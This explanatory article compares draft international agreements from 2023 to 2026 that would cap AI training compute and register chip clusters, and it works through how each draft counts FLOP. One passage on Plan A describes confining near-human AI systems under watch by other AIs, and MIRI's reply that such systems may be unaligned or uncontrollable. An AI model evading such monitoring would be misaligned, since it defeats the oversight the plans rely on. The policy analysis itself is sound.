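# Limits on AI training runs and reporting duties in draft international AI agreements, 2023 to 2026

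## What are these draft agreements, and what do they try to limit?

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have published drafts of international agreements that would cap the computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model and put large collections of AI chips under international supervision. Some are treaty texts with numbered articles, and the rest are policy plans or studies of enforcement. None is in force. The drafters worry about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all intellectual tasks. Several large companies are trying to build it, and the drafters believe nobody yet knows how to control it.

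The drafts mostly limit the number of additions and multiplications used to make a model. They limit this rather than "superintelligence" itself because nobody has a test that would recognise superintelligence in advance, so a law against it would be hard to apply.

### How developers make a model, and how to count the work

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. A computer feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the word that follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. A full training run repeats this process over trillions of words. Developers split the work among thousands of specialised chips in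 one data centre, connected by fast cables because the chips constantly exchange results.

This first large run is called pre-training. Post-training then turns the text predictor into a usable assistant, and may use worked examples or trial and error with a score for good answers. The most detailed draft, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), counts both stages as training runs because its definition covers any computation that optimises a model's parameters.

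Inference is running a model after training to get an answer. The parameters stay fixed. One answer needs a tiny fraction of the arithmetic that training needed, but a popular model produces a great many answers, using the same kinds of chip. A data center full of AI chips may therefore be training a new model or running an existing one, and it is impossible to tell which from the hardware alone.

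The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for fractions. A chip's speed is the rate at which it performs these operations, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses FLOP for the total and FLOPS for the rate, a common convention that often leads to misreadings.

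Drafters prefer to measure the speed of a whole cluster in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used AI chip from the American company NVIDIA. Scher and colleagues set the unit at 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in training. That is three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to the *Summary* of the same draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where the drafters work.

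Speed and total are connected by a short multiplication. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 H100s for thirty days, which is 2,592,000 seconds, and the chips spend 40 percent of their theoretical capacity on useful work, because they often wait for data:

1,000 chips × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.40 × 2,592,000 s ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros), roughly where two of the drafts begin their ban. A single H100 would need about 82 years to do the same work. MIRI names GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The 1,000 chips in the example would need nearly ten months to do that much computation.

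Five hundred chips running for sixty days do the same total computation as a thousand running for thirty, so a cap on the total also needs a rule about how much computing speed each party may hold. Scher and colleagues rely on such a rule because, if nobody can run a large cluster unmonitored, an illegally large training run on unmonitored hardware becomes too slow to be worth trying.

### Why the limit falls on computation

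A developer must book chips and time before a large training run, so a regulator can know roughly how many floating-point operations (FLOP) the run will use before the model exists. Nobody can know the model's capabilities in advance in the same way, but researchers have found that capabilities tend to rise with training computation, and they call the fitted curves scaling laws. A large FLOP total is therefore a warning sign. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals published from 2023 on and found that most use the total as an initial filter to pick out the models worth regulating.

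Scholefield and colleagues describe the obvious alternative, testing the models themselves, as immature. Small changes in the wording of a question can shift a model's score a lot, and nobody can list in advance all the ways a system could do harm. They cite the British government's AI Security Institute, which has written that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Test results are also hard to interpret for policy. A model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably cannot help anyone make a weapon, but a model that passes may also be harmless.

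Timing is the other trouble with tests, and to my mind's eye of a regulator the worse one.

A model can be evaluated only after someone has trained it. Scher and colleagues want to stop training before it produces a model that could do catastrophic harm merely by running. Once such a model exists, governments would have to police inference as well as training, which would require far more intrusive controls.

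Chips are also practical to regulate because they are expensive, specialised and made by very few firms. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC depends on machines that only one company, ASML, makes. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000, so the thousand in the example above would cost roughly $30 million. Purchases on that scale leave far more records than software, which anyone can copy.

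Computation is still a flawed measure of danger. The scaling laws are observed patterns that no theory guarantees, and Scholefield and colleagues cite critics who argue that this limits the laws' use as a proxy for risk. Better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computation, so any fixed limit becomes less restrictive over time. Newer models also gain ability by doing more computation at inference, which a cap on training doesn't cover. But the alternatives have problems too. The number of parameters tends to follow training computation and is harder to monitor, and there is no standard way to measure the quality of training data. Al Ramiah and colleagues call computation a pragmatic, if indirect, proxy, which seems about right. The European Union's AI Act and a former US executive order had already made training FLOP the basis for deciding which developers owe extra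 duties, though neither bans a run for its size.

### Who wrote what

The oldest draft is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, published in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). It is written as treaty text in fourteen articles and borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would ban AI systems above one computing threshold and regulate those above a lower one. They would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, whatever the FLOP count. The enforcement clauses contain little detail, and states promise to negotiate an international agency later. A companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), presents the cap alongside two other policies, a multinational consortium for advanced AI and a duty on developers to show that their systems are safe.

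*A Narrow Path* (2024, revised 2025) is a policy plan from the campaign group ControlAI, written by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. In its first phase, countries would pass laws and set up institutions meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. They would then build international bodies to keep those measures from collapsing under rivalry between states. In the last phase, scientists would work on powerful AI that people can control.

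Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that people should not build human-level AI or superintelligence, and should build other kinds of AI instead. An appendix sketches how this might begin. The US government would ask every company that is based in the country, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop new training runs above a limit, and would press other governments to follow. Aguirre would cap the speed of inference as well as the total computation used in training.

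Scholefield and colleagues' March 2025 review ends by recommending a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Two of the review's three authors work at the Existential Risk Observatory. The review outlines how the treaty would work but does not draft its articles. Above a threshold, developers would submit to audits of their models, security and management. An international network of government safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

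The September 2025 paper by Al Ramiah and seven colleagues, one of them from the campaign group PauseAI, is usually called the Pause Button paper. It examines how chip registries, export controls and hardware that blocks computation beyond a set amount could make a ban on large runs hard to break, but it does not cover diplomacy.

The draft by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, is the most complete. It has fifteen articles, with notes on the reasoning and on precedents from arms control. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. In practice, it relies mostly on a presumption that any unauthorised development beyond the agreement's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, regardless of the developer's intent.

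Miotti worked on both the 2023 treaty and *A Narrow Path*, and Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from earlier work at MIRI. Because the six drafts are not independent, any agreement between them on a mechanism or a number is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Versions of the MIRI text

The MIRI draft has a predecessor, and a reader who mixes the two will get the institutions wrong. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its website carries a model treaty, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters cheerfully admit that they are neither policymakers nor versed in international law. The Technical Governance Team reworked that text into its report of November 2025 and has revised the report since. The main differences between the treaty and the newest revision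 are these:

| | Annotated treaty | Agreement, newest revision |
|---|---|---|
| Core promise | Each party "shall not develop" superintelligence | Each party "does not develop" superintelligence |
| Executive Council | Fifteen states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones | The United States and China at first |
| Council decisions | Mostly by majority vote | By consensus; each member can veto the technical body |
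| Body that runs the system | International Superintelligence Agency | Coalition Technical Body |
| Who pays | All parties | Members of the Executive Council |
| One H100-equivalent | 990 trillion FLOP/s | 989 trillion FLOP/s |
| What makes a chip cluster large enough to cover | Computing speed | Computing speed or total chip memory |
| Approved training techniques | No list | A list that the technical body maintains |

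The move from "treaty" to "agreement" is mostly rhetorical, but the institutions have changed in substance. The earlier text gave every party a vote in a general conference and assigned verification to a central agency. In the newer one, two powers govern, and other states would join an arrangement they do not control. Each of the two powers checks on the other largely with its own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues defend this design as a reflection of where AI development happens and how little the two governments trust each other.

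Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the paper under the same title on 15 July 2026, in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. That version contains only the main argument, and they refer readers to the longer report for the appendices, which contain the agreement's articles. In every version, the drafters either describe their numbers as best guesses or leave them to the appendix, where they are described that way.

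### Halting progress, or supervising it

The drafters disagree about what the limits are for. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. They would lift it only under conditions such as a years-long record of solved problems in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They write that a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially but might also fall short. Miotti's treaty similarly includes a moratorium that an agency may lift once it has compelling evidence that it can build such systems safely.

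The treaty by Scholefield and colleagues reverses the default by letting development above the threshold continue unless the auditors object. Plan A, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in July 2026, goes further in the same direction, though it is a scenario with technical supplements and no treaty text. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, describes how the United States and China would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can audit. They would then jointly raise a ceiling on AI capabilities, pausing for about ten years at the level of the most capable humans and using those systems to work on alignment. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

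The argument against a long halt is that it may not last. Astral Codex Ten points to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in 2026, and to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. During a halt, a state that had hidden a small share of its chips would keep working in secret, and ordinary hardware would keep improving. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty, MIRI's chief model, has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. Even so, India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues think that even one comparable failure with superintelligence would be too many.

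The deeper disagreement is over whether people can safely put near-genius AI systems to work on alignment. Plan A would confine such systems to guarded data centres and have other AIs watch them, so that the work could proceed even if they were not fully trustworthy. Scher and colleagues answer that early human-level systems may be neither aligned nor controllable, and that systems clever enough to solve the problem quickly would be more dangerous to create. Nobody has tested whether the approach would work. Both camps nevertheless want governments to begin by finding the chips and keeping track of them, which a government could start doing before deciding on the rest.

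## Which training runs would be banned, and how is a run's size counted?

Most of the draft agreements set a ban threshold, a total number of FLOP that no training run may exceed. The highest ban threshold is a thousand times the lowest. Most drafts also set a lower oversight threshold, above which a developer needs a licence or an inspector's approval, or must at least register the run.

| Draft | Ban threshold (FLOP) | Oversight threshold (FLOP) | What applies above the oversight threshold |
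|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 treaty | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | National safety rules, for example outside audits |
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴, and 10²³ for post-training | 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| Pause Button paper | 10²⁵ | None listed | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | A licence |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Registration with a US agency |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | None | A computing threshold | Audits, after which safety institutes may pause the work |

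The figures for *A Narrow Path* and the Pause Button paper come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares the thresholds in four drafts. Koopmanschap co-wrote the Pause Button paper, so the figure for that paper should be reliable. *How to Catch a GPU* classes Aguirre's lower threshold as a licensing rule, but according to the *Appendixes* of *Keep the Future Human*, companies at that threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, only have to enter the run in a government database.

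The proposed bans differ in scope. Under Miotti's treaty, states would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using a system trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The article makes no exception for existing systems, so as written it would take GPT-4 offline and make it illegal to keep a copy of a large open model. Scher and colleagues would ban only new training, and people could keep running the models they already have.

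Miotti and Wasil add an exception, missing from the treaty's general obligations, that would let a multinational consortium build systems above the threshold while everyone else stopped. Scholefield and colleagues' review found the same design in other proposals. Tolga Bilge, later a co-author of *A Narrow Path*, proposed a joint laboratory for everything above 10²³ FLOP. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would hand development to an international lab once the risk became intolerable, and they give no FLOP figure. Scholefield and colleagues' own treaty does not ban any run for its size alone.

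### Where existing models fall

Most estimates of the computation used to train individual models come from Epoch AI, a research group that works from public information. Scher and colleagues use its data to place two open models just above the threshold for their ban: DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 is about 3 × 10²⁴. The 2023 treaty and the MIRI draft would ban repeating any of these runs, but the other four would allow it.

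GPT-4 was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would also break the Pause Button limit. MIRI counted about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, and Scher and colleagues put the number above 10²⁴ FLOP at 50 to 100 as of the middle of that year.

The leading models of 2026 are almost certainly above 10²⁵ FLOP, because GPT-4 was already above that level three years earlier. Developers publish too little about their largest runs to estimate confidently whether any has passed 10²⁷ FLOP, but that limit seems to be within reach. If the chips do useful work 40 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, 100,000 H100s would need nearly ten months to perform 10²⁷ operations, and a million would need about 29 days.

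A large company could also afford a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. In a post explaining its thresholds, MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about a billion dollars, and Aguirre estimates that the industry invests hundreds of billions in AI each year.

The 2023 treaty's oversight threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, at the bottom of the table, would cost only about a thousand dollars to reach and take a month on a single H100. A graduate student could cross it over a summer and would then have to give the state evidence of "appropriate regulations and safeguards". The treaty's examples of these include third-party auditing and probabilistic risk assessment.

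Existing laws that use FLOP to assign extra duties set higher thresholds than MIRI's proposed ban. A reader of MIRI's post pointed out that the EU's AI Act starts its systemic-risk category at 10²⁵ FLOP, and that California's SB 53 counts a model as "frontier" from 10²⁶. The reader expected officials to object that MIRI would ban runs that no regulator yet considers remarkable, and suggested that the legal thresholds were based more on political feasibility than on safety analysis. The MIRI researcher who replied agreed, and hoped the post would provide some of the missing analysis.

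### The case for 10²⁴

Miotti and Wasil describe 10²⁴ FLOP as around the amount of computation used to train ChatGPT. They chose this limit because they thought human-level AI was close. In 1998, the roboticist Hans Moravec had extrapolated hardware trends and expected computers to match the brain's processing power around the 2020s. GPT-4 had just scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%. Miotti and Wasil also thought a low limit would affect little AI development, since the great majority of it needs far less computation.

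This is a decent argument for worrying soon, but it doesn't justify choosing 10²⁴ FLOP over 10²³ or 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil also warn twice that a threshold set "too low" would let human-level AI through. They presumably mean too lax, because a low cap on FLOP would do the opposite.

MIRI concedes in its post that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, or even a system that can do AI research by itself. Scaling laws relate training computation to cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and companies use them to forecast a large model's loss from a series of small ones. But nobody can tell from the loss alone whether a model could run a laboratory. Someone would have to relate the loss to test scores and then relate the scores to real-world abilities, which is notoriously hard. The forecasts also assume that algorithms and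 data stay the same, and both are improving fast. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible after a halt had stopped that progress.

MIRI acknowledges that both thresholds are bets for now. Banning runs above 10²⁴ FLOP is a bet that nobody can train a superintelligence within that limit using the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts. The oversight threshold of 10²² FLOP has to hold even against illicit research. Inspectors would allow only approved techniques in runs above it, so anyone with a secret new method would have to use it in a smaller run. The bet is that 10²² FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence even with such a method. That seems a good reason to set the oversight threshold a hundred times lower than the ban.

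MIRI justifies such low limits by comparing AI development to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible driver brakes. It also sees some signs that the danger is near. AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI had announced that it intended to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

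Scher and colleagues therefore set the threshold for the ban at a third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, and less than a tenth of GPT-4's, to leave a buffer against better algorithms. MIRI expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, during which a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce steadily better models. Arms control has precedents for a limit below what has already been built. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made its signatories scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the two nuclear superpowers to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. Unlike those treaties, the MIRI draft would leave existing models above the limit in service.

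A lower threshold is safer but harder to enforce, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips is far harder to notice than one of 10²⁶ on 100,000. MIRI gave this little weight, but it did check that the thresholds fit the largest cluster people could keep without monitoring. That cluster, 16 H100s, would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ operations and about a week to perform 10²², assuming the chips run at full theoretical speed. At 40 percent of that speed, the times become five years and about 18 days respectively, so MIRI's estimates are cautious. The time needed to reach 10²² also explains the oversight threshold, since a hobbyist won't cross it by accident.

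Another reader of the post would start from what governments can enforce. Superintelligence might turn out to need only 10²⁰ FLOP, the reader argued, or about a day of computing on one H100. No government could police training runs that small, so a plan should not depend on their doing so. The objection is fair, and no choice of threshold answers it. MIRI's closest reply is its separate limits on research.

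MIRI would like the world to have the most capable AI that doesn't add much to the risk of catastrophe. It sets the threshold for a ban below the frontier only because nobody can say how much further up the danger begins. Unlike MIRI, someone worried mainly about jobs might want AI frozen at today's level, because even a modest improvement could put people out of work.

### Why others would go a thousand times higher

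The gap is odd because some of the same people proposed both the lower and the higher limits. Miotti proposed 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023 and a year later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, which proposes 10²⁷. Bilge went from 10²³ to 10²⁷. Yet the 2023 treaty predicts that its thresholds will need to come down as algorithms improve, so on safety grounds alone the number should have fallen.

By 2025, dozens of companies had already done work that a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have outlawed, which may be one reason the limit was set higher. The purpose of the ban is a better explanation. Aguirre (2025, Chapter 8) distinguishes developments that governments must prohibit from those they must manage. He puts runaway progress to superintelligence in the first group, where he wants definitions to be as crisp as possible. He puts powerful general-purpose AI, which he notes we already have, in the second. A ban based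 on this distinction has to start above the models in use.

For systems below the ban, Aguirre's Keep the Future Human appendix sets rules according to whether they are strong in autonomy (acting over many steps without supervision), generality (coping with tasks nobody trained them for) and intelligence (matching human experts). He rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality. A system strong in two would need registration before training and a safety case (a documented argument that the risk stays within bounds) before deployment. One strong in all three would need a national authority's approval before training, however few FLOP it used. Developers of advanced systems would also be liable for any harm, even without proof of fault, unless they qualified for an exemption. One exemption covers models below a computing limit at least ten times lower than the caps.

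The first phase of *A Narrow Path* also combines a FLOP limit with other measures, including licences and a prohibition on AI systems that improve other AI systems. In both plans the 10²⁷ FLOP limit is a backstop, whereas MIRI's draft relies mainly on its training ban and its limits on research.

The higher ban therefore works only as well as the rules for runs below it. Under those rules, regulators must judge a model's capabilities, which the FLOP count was supposed to make unnecessary. If a regulator misjudges a model of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the higher ban will not correct the mistake, because the model falls below the limit. Aguirre's appendix also presents 10²⁷ as an assumed figure in a worked example, and an international agency could later lower it or, with strong enough guarantees of safety, raise it.

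### Which operations count

A limit in FLOP also depends on what counts as one operation. Computers store fractions in a fixed number of bits, such as 32, 16 or 8, and fewer bits make the number less exact. Neural networks tolerate rough arithmetic well, so developers use fewer bits to save time and memory. An H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and gives no rate for converting other formats. Read literally, this definition would count zero FLOP for a model trained entirely in 16-bit arithmetic. Courts would hopefully reject that reading, but it is not obvious how other formats should be counted instead. The choice could decide whether a run of 3 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations, about the size of DeepSeek-V3's, is banned. If every operation counts as one FLOP, the run is three times the limit. If operations count in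 proportion to their bits, each 8-bit operation is a quarter of a FLOP, so the total is 7.5 × 10²³ and the run is legal.

Scher and colleagues close this gap by counting twice. A developer converts the run into 16-bit equivalents, also adds up the operations in whatever format the chips used, and takes the higher figure. The definition does not spell out the conversion, but the draft's formula for chip performance weights operations by their bits, and the same weighting would be natural here. It would work like this:

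- 3 × 10²⁴ operations in 8-bit arithmetic equal 1.5 × 10²⁴ in 16-bit. The raw count is higher, so the run counts as 3 × 10²⁴.
- 6 × 10²³ operations in 32-bit arithmetic equal 1.2 × 10²⁴ in 16-bit. The converted count is higher, so the run counts as 1.2 × 10²⁴ and breaks the ban.

On paper, switching number formats gains nothing, but it may save time. MIRI's figure of 730 days for 16 unmonitored H100s to reach 10²⁴ operations assumes 16-bit speed. In 8-bit arithmetic, the same chips could do it in about a year. Aguirre measures computation "in FLOP or other units" and names no format, which leaves a factor of two or four unsettled.

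### Where a run begins and ends

The MIRI draft defines a training run broadly. Its definition lists pre-training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually for a particular purpose) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It also includes self-play, where a model improves by competing with copies of itself, and large searches over training settings, as long as they update parameters. It excludes work that doesn't change the parameters, such as writing a better prompt.

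The 2023 treaty does not define a training run. Its thresholds apply to a system and depend on "the compute required to develop" it. That wording is broad enough to cover every stage of development. It also leaves room for dispute, because a developer that used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP inefficiently could argue that a competent one would have required only half as much.

Aguirre defines a model's Training Compute as the total of all earlier computations that could have changed the model if they had come out differently. This includes the computation used to prepare the data. If another model wrote some of that data, the computation used to train that model also counts, and so on back through earlier models. The count stops where a human has made a significant change to the material. In doubtful cases, the computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it had no influence.

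For a single network trained on text written by people, this method gives the same figure as the usual one. For a fine-tuned model, it adds the computation used for fine-tuning and for preparing the fine-tuning data to the original model's total. Each computation should count only once, even if it contributed to the finished model by several routes, because the method gathers a set of computations.

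Aguirre argues in *Chapter 8* that computation can be measured and audited with relatively little ambiguity once good rules exist. Three difficult cases show how close the drafts have come to such rules.

### A fine-tune of an older open model

Suppose an agreement is in force and a company downloads DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can do, and trains it further with 3 × 10²³ FLOP. This would take about nine days on a thousand H100s.

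The MIRI draft treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and bans it above 10²³ FLOP, barring a special exception. Scher and colleagues explain that many existing models were trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and can't be recalled because their developers have released the weights. Governments can still stop people from making large changes to these models.

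The rule bans more than this reasoning supports. Suppose the company fine-tunes a much smaller old model, adding 3 × 10²³ FLOP to the 5 × 10²³ used to train it, for a total of 8 × 10²³. The company could seek approval to train a new model from scratch with that much computation, because the ban starts at 10²⁴, but it may not fine-tune the old model to reach the same total.

The draft is also unclear about whether the 10²³ FLOP limit on post-training would apply to models begun after the agreement came into force. It would under the draft's definition of post-training, which covers any training run after a model's pre-training. But the commentary describes the limit as meant for models created before then. Suppose a developer planned a new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10²³ of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning would exceed the limit under the definition,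 but the limit wouldn't apply under the commentary. Somebody would have to settle this early, because developers are putting more of their effort into reinforcement learning.

Aguirre would add the two stages of the DeepSeek fine-tune and get about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below even his registration threshold, so the company would have no duties based on the run's size. The total is also below the Pause Button limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, and Koopmanschap and Barten list no separate post-training limit for that proposal. They report that *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for any modification that increases the model's capabilities, whatever its size in FLOP. This test is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but someone has to judge whether the capabilities increased.

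Miotti's treaty never reaches the question. DeepSeek-V3 is already over 10²⁴ FLOP, so the company broke the law by having it.

### One project in many runs

A developer who needs 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model might split the work into ten runs of 5 × 10²³, each starting from the previous run's weights. Every run would be below MIRI's main limit. But from the second run on, the developer would be training a model that has finished pre-training, and each run would exceed the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP. That limit therefore also blocks the simplest way of splitting a run, whether or not its drafters intended this, which is a good reason to apply it to new models.

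A more patient developer could train the model to just under 10²⁴ FLOP and then continue with about forty runs of just under 10²³ FLOP each. The definitions contain no rule for adding these runs together. Each run would still need approval because it exceeds 10²² FLOP, and an inspector who saw the same model repeatedly could refuse. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, and about five hundred of them would cover the whole project.

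To stop developers from splitting a large run into smaller ones, the draft has to rely partly on its limit on unmonitored chips. Sixteen H100s working at full 16-bit speed would need ten years to perform 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors would be monitoring larger clusters. A judge might also treat a chain of runs as one computational process, since the definition includes forms of training that proceed in stages. It would be safer to state this explicitly. The draft already forbids states to break up a cluster of chips to escape monitoring, and a similar sentence about runs would be easy to add.

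Splitting a training run into smaller ones does not reduce its counted size under Aguirre's method. The earlier runs shaped the weights from which the later ones started, so all of them are part of the model's causal history. Splitting probably has no effect under Miotti's treaty either, because its threshold applies to a system and everything required to develop it, though no article addresses splitting.

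Parallel runs are harder to count under Aguirre's proposal. If a developer trains several models and discards most of them "on the basis of human judgment", the discarded ones don't count. A company could use 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train each of twenty models, let its staff choose the best, and report only 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a twentieth of the total. If a program made the choice instead, the losing runs would seem to count, because a different score for one of them could have changed which model was kept. It is strange for the total to depend on whether a person or a program chooses. Under the MIRI draft, a large search over training settings is itself a training run, so all twenty attempts could count together.

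### A model trained on a larger model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large model's answers. The small model can acquire much of the large one's skill with a fraction of the computation. For example, the large model might take 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the small one 5 × 10²³.

In his appendix, Aguirre addresses this case explicitly and counts the training of both models toward the small model's total. The total is slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is below the level he would ban. It is less clear whether the developer has to register. The ban refers to Training Compute, which he defines by causal history, but the registration rule refers only to training runs estimated above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the small model's own run is far below that.

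This method can put even a very small training run over the limit. If a student used a laptop to train a tiny model on answers from two unrelated models of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, both legal, the tiny model would inherit more than 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP and break the ban. Web pages cause a related difficulty, because they now include a great deal of text written by chatbots. A developer who trains on them would have to show that the chatbots had no influence on the result, or that people had significantly changed the chatbots' text. Otherwise the new model's count would include the training compute of every chatbot in the collection. The causal count is a thorough defence against evasion, but as a measure of how dangerous a model is, it can be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

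It also requires figures that the developer may not have, since companies seldom publish how much computation they used to train the models whose answers they sell. Aguirre mentions that attested training could help. In this technique, the training procedure produces a cryptographic proof of the code, data and computation that went into the model, so a small developer could add up certified totals. This would work only for models trained after the system exists.

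Miotti's treaty has no provision on distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. One could argue that the large model's training was part of the computation required to develop the small one, or that it was someone else's project and so should not count.

MIRI's definition of a training run appears to exclude both the large model's training and the answers it produces from the small model's total, because producing answers is inference. The run would then count as 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the ban threshold. It would need approval and could use only techniques on the technical body's list. The draft includes data generation among the methods it defines, so the body could leave distillation off the list, but the definitions don't settle whether it should. The treatment of distillation matters more under this draft than under the 2023 treaty, because MIRI would let people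 keep using dozens of models above its own ban threshold, and any of them could be used as a teacher.

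## Which computing clusters would have to be registered?

Limits on training runs work only if somebody knows where the large computers are, because developers could otherwise train on hidden hardware. The MIRI draft therefore sets up a register of AI chips, with deadlines, serial numbers and rules for disposing of chips that no longer work. The 2023 treaty covers the subject in a few lines. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre set limits on computing speed, though Aguirre's apply to models rather than clusters.

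### What counts as a cluster

Under the MIRI draft, states would register every "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of AI chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Owners usually buy H100s in servers of eight, so two servers stay within the limit. Scher and colleagues' examples of covered clusters include three such servers in one building, a single cabinet of 72 newer NVIDIA chips, and every supercomputer.

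Chips count together if they meet any of three conditions: they are in the same place, the links between their machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or their owners have networked them to work on the same job. The speed threshold is higher than almost any internet connection outside a data centre but lower than the cables inside one, so people with ordinary connections should never cross it by accident.

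Co-located servers count as one cluster even if no network connects them. The draft does not define "co-located", but its example refers to servers in the same building. If three research groups at a university each kept one eight-chip server in the same basement, the servers would together form a covered cluster, even if the groups had no contact with each other.

Consumer hardware could count too. By MIRI's comparison, somewhere between 48 and 160 gaming computers would equal 16 H100s. Gaming cards are not designed primarily for AI, but the definition of an AI chip can include hardware that people could "effectively" repurpose. An animation studio or a large gaming café might therefore have to register. I doubt the drafters want to cover gaming cafés, and they leave the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex that nobody has written yet.

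### Why memory became a second test

The first version of the draft measured a cluster only by its speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) announced a second test to address distributed training, in which many small groups of chips each work on part of the data and exchange results over the internet. The draft already banned using this method to get around the limit, because chips networked for one job count as one cluster. But an inspector who found one of the groups would see a legal number of chips, and its owner could deny any connection to the rest.

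The new test covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips. Sixteen H100s have that much. Each group in a distributed run needs enough memory to hold the model or its share of it, so a cap on memory limits what one small site can contribute. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites. These estimates are rough because they come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried.

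The change would also affect honest owners. NVIDIA's H200 has the same speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. An owner could keep 16 H200s under the speed test but only nine under the memory test. Two ordinary eight-chip H200 servers in one building were legal under the old definition but would be a covered cluster under the new one.

The rest of the draft is not fully consistent with the definition. Article V, which contains the rules for the register, still describes an exempt stockpile as one with a capacity below 16 H100-equivalents, and an H100-equivalent is a unit of speed. The definition would probably prevail in a dispute, but the wording would be easy to fix.

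### The first 120 days

Once the agreement entered into force, each state would have 120 days to find every covered cluster on its territory, list the chips, bring them into facilities declared to the Coalition Technical Body, and submit its register. For each cluster, the register would give the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where these exist, and the connections between them. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections than inference does, so this information gives some indication of what the chips could be doing. States would update the register at least every 90 days.

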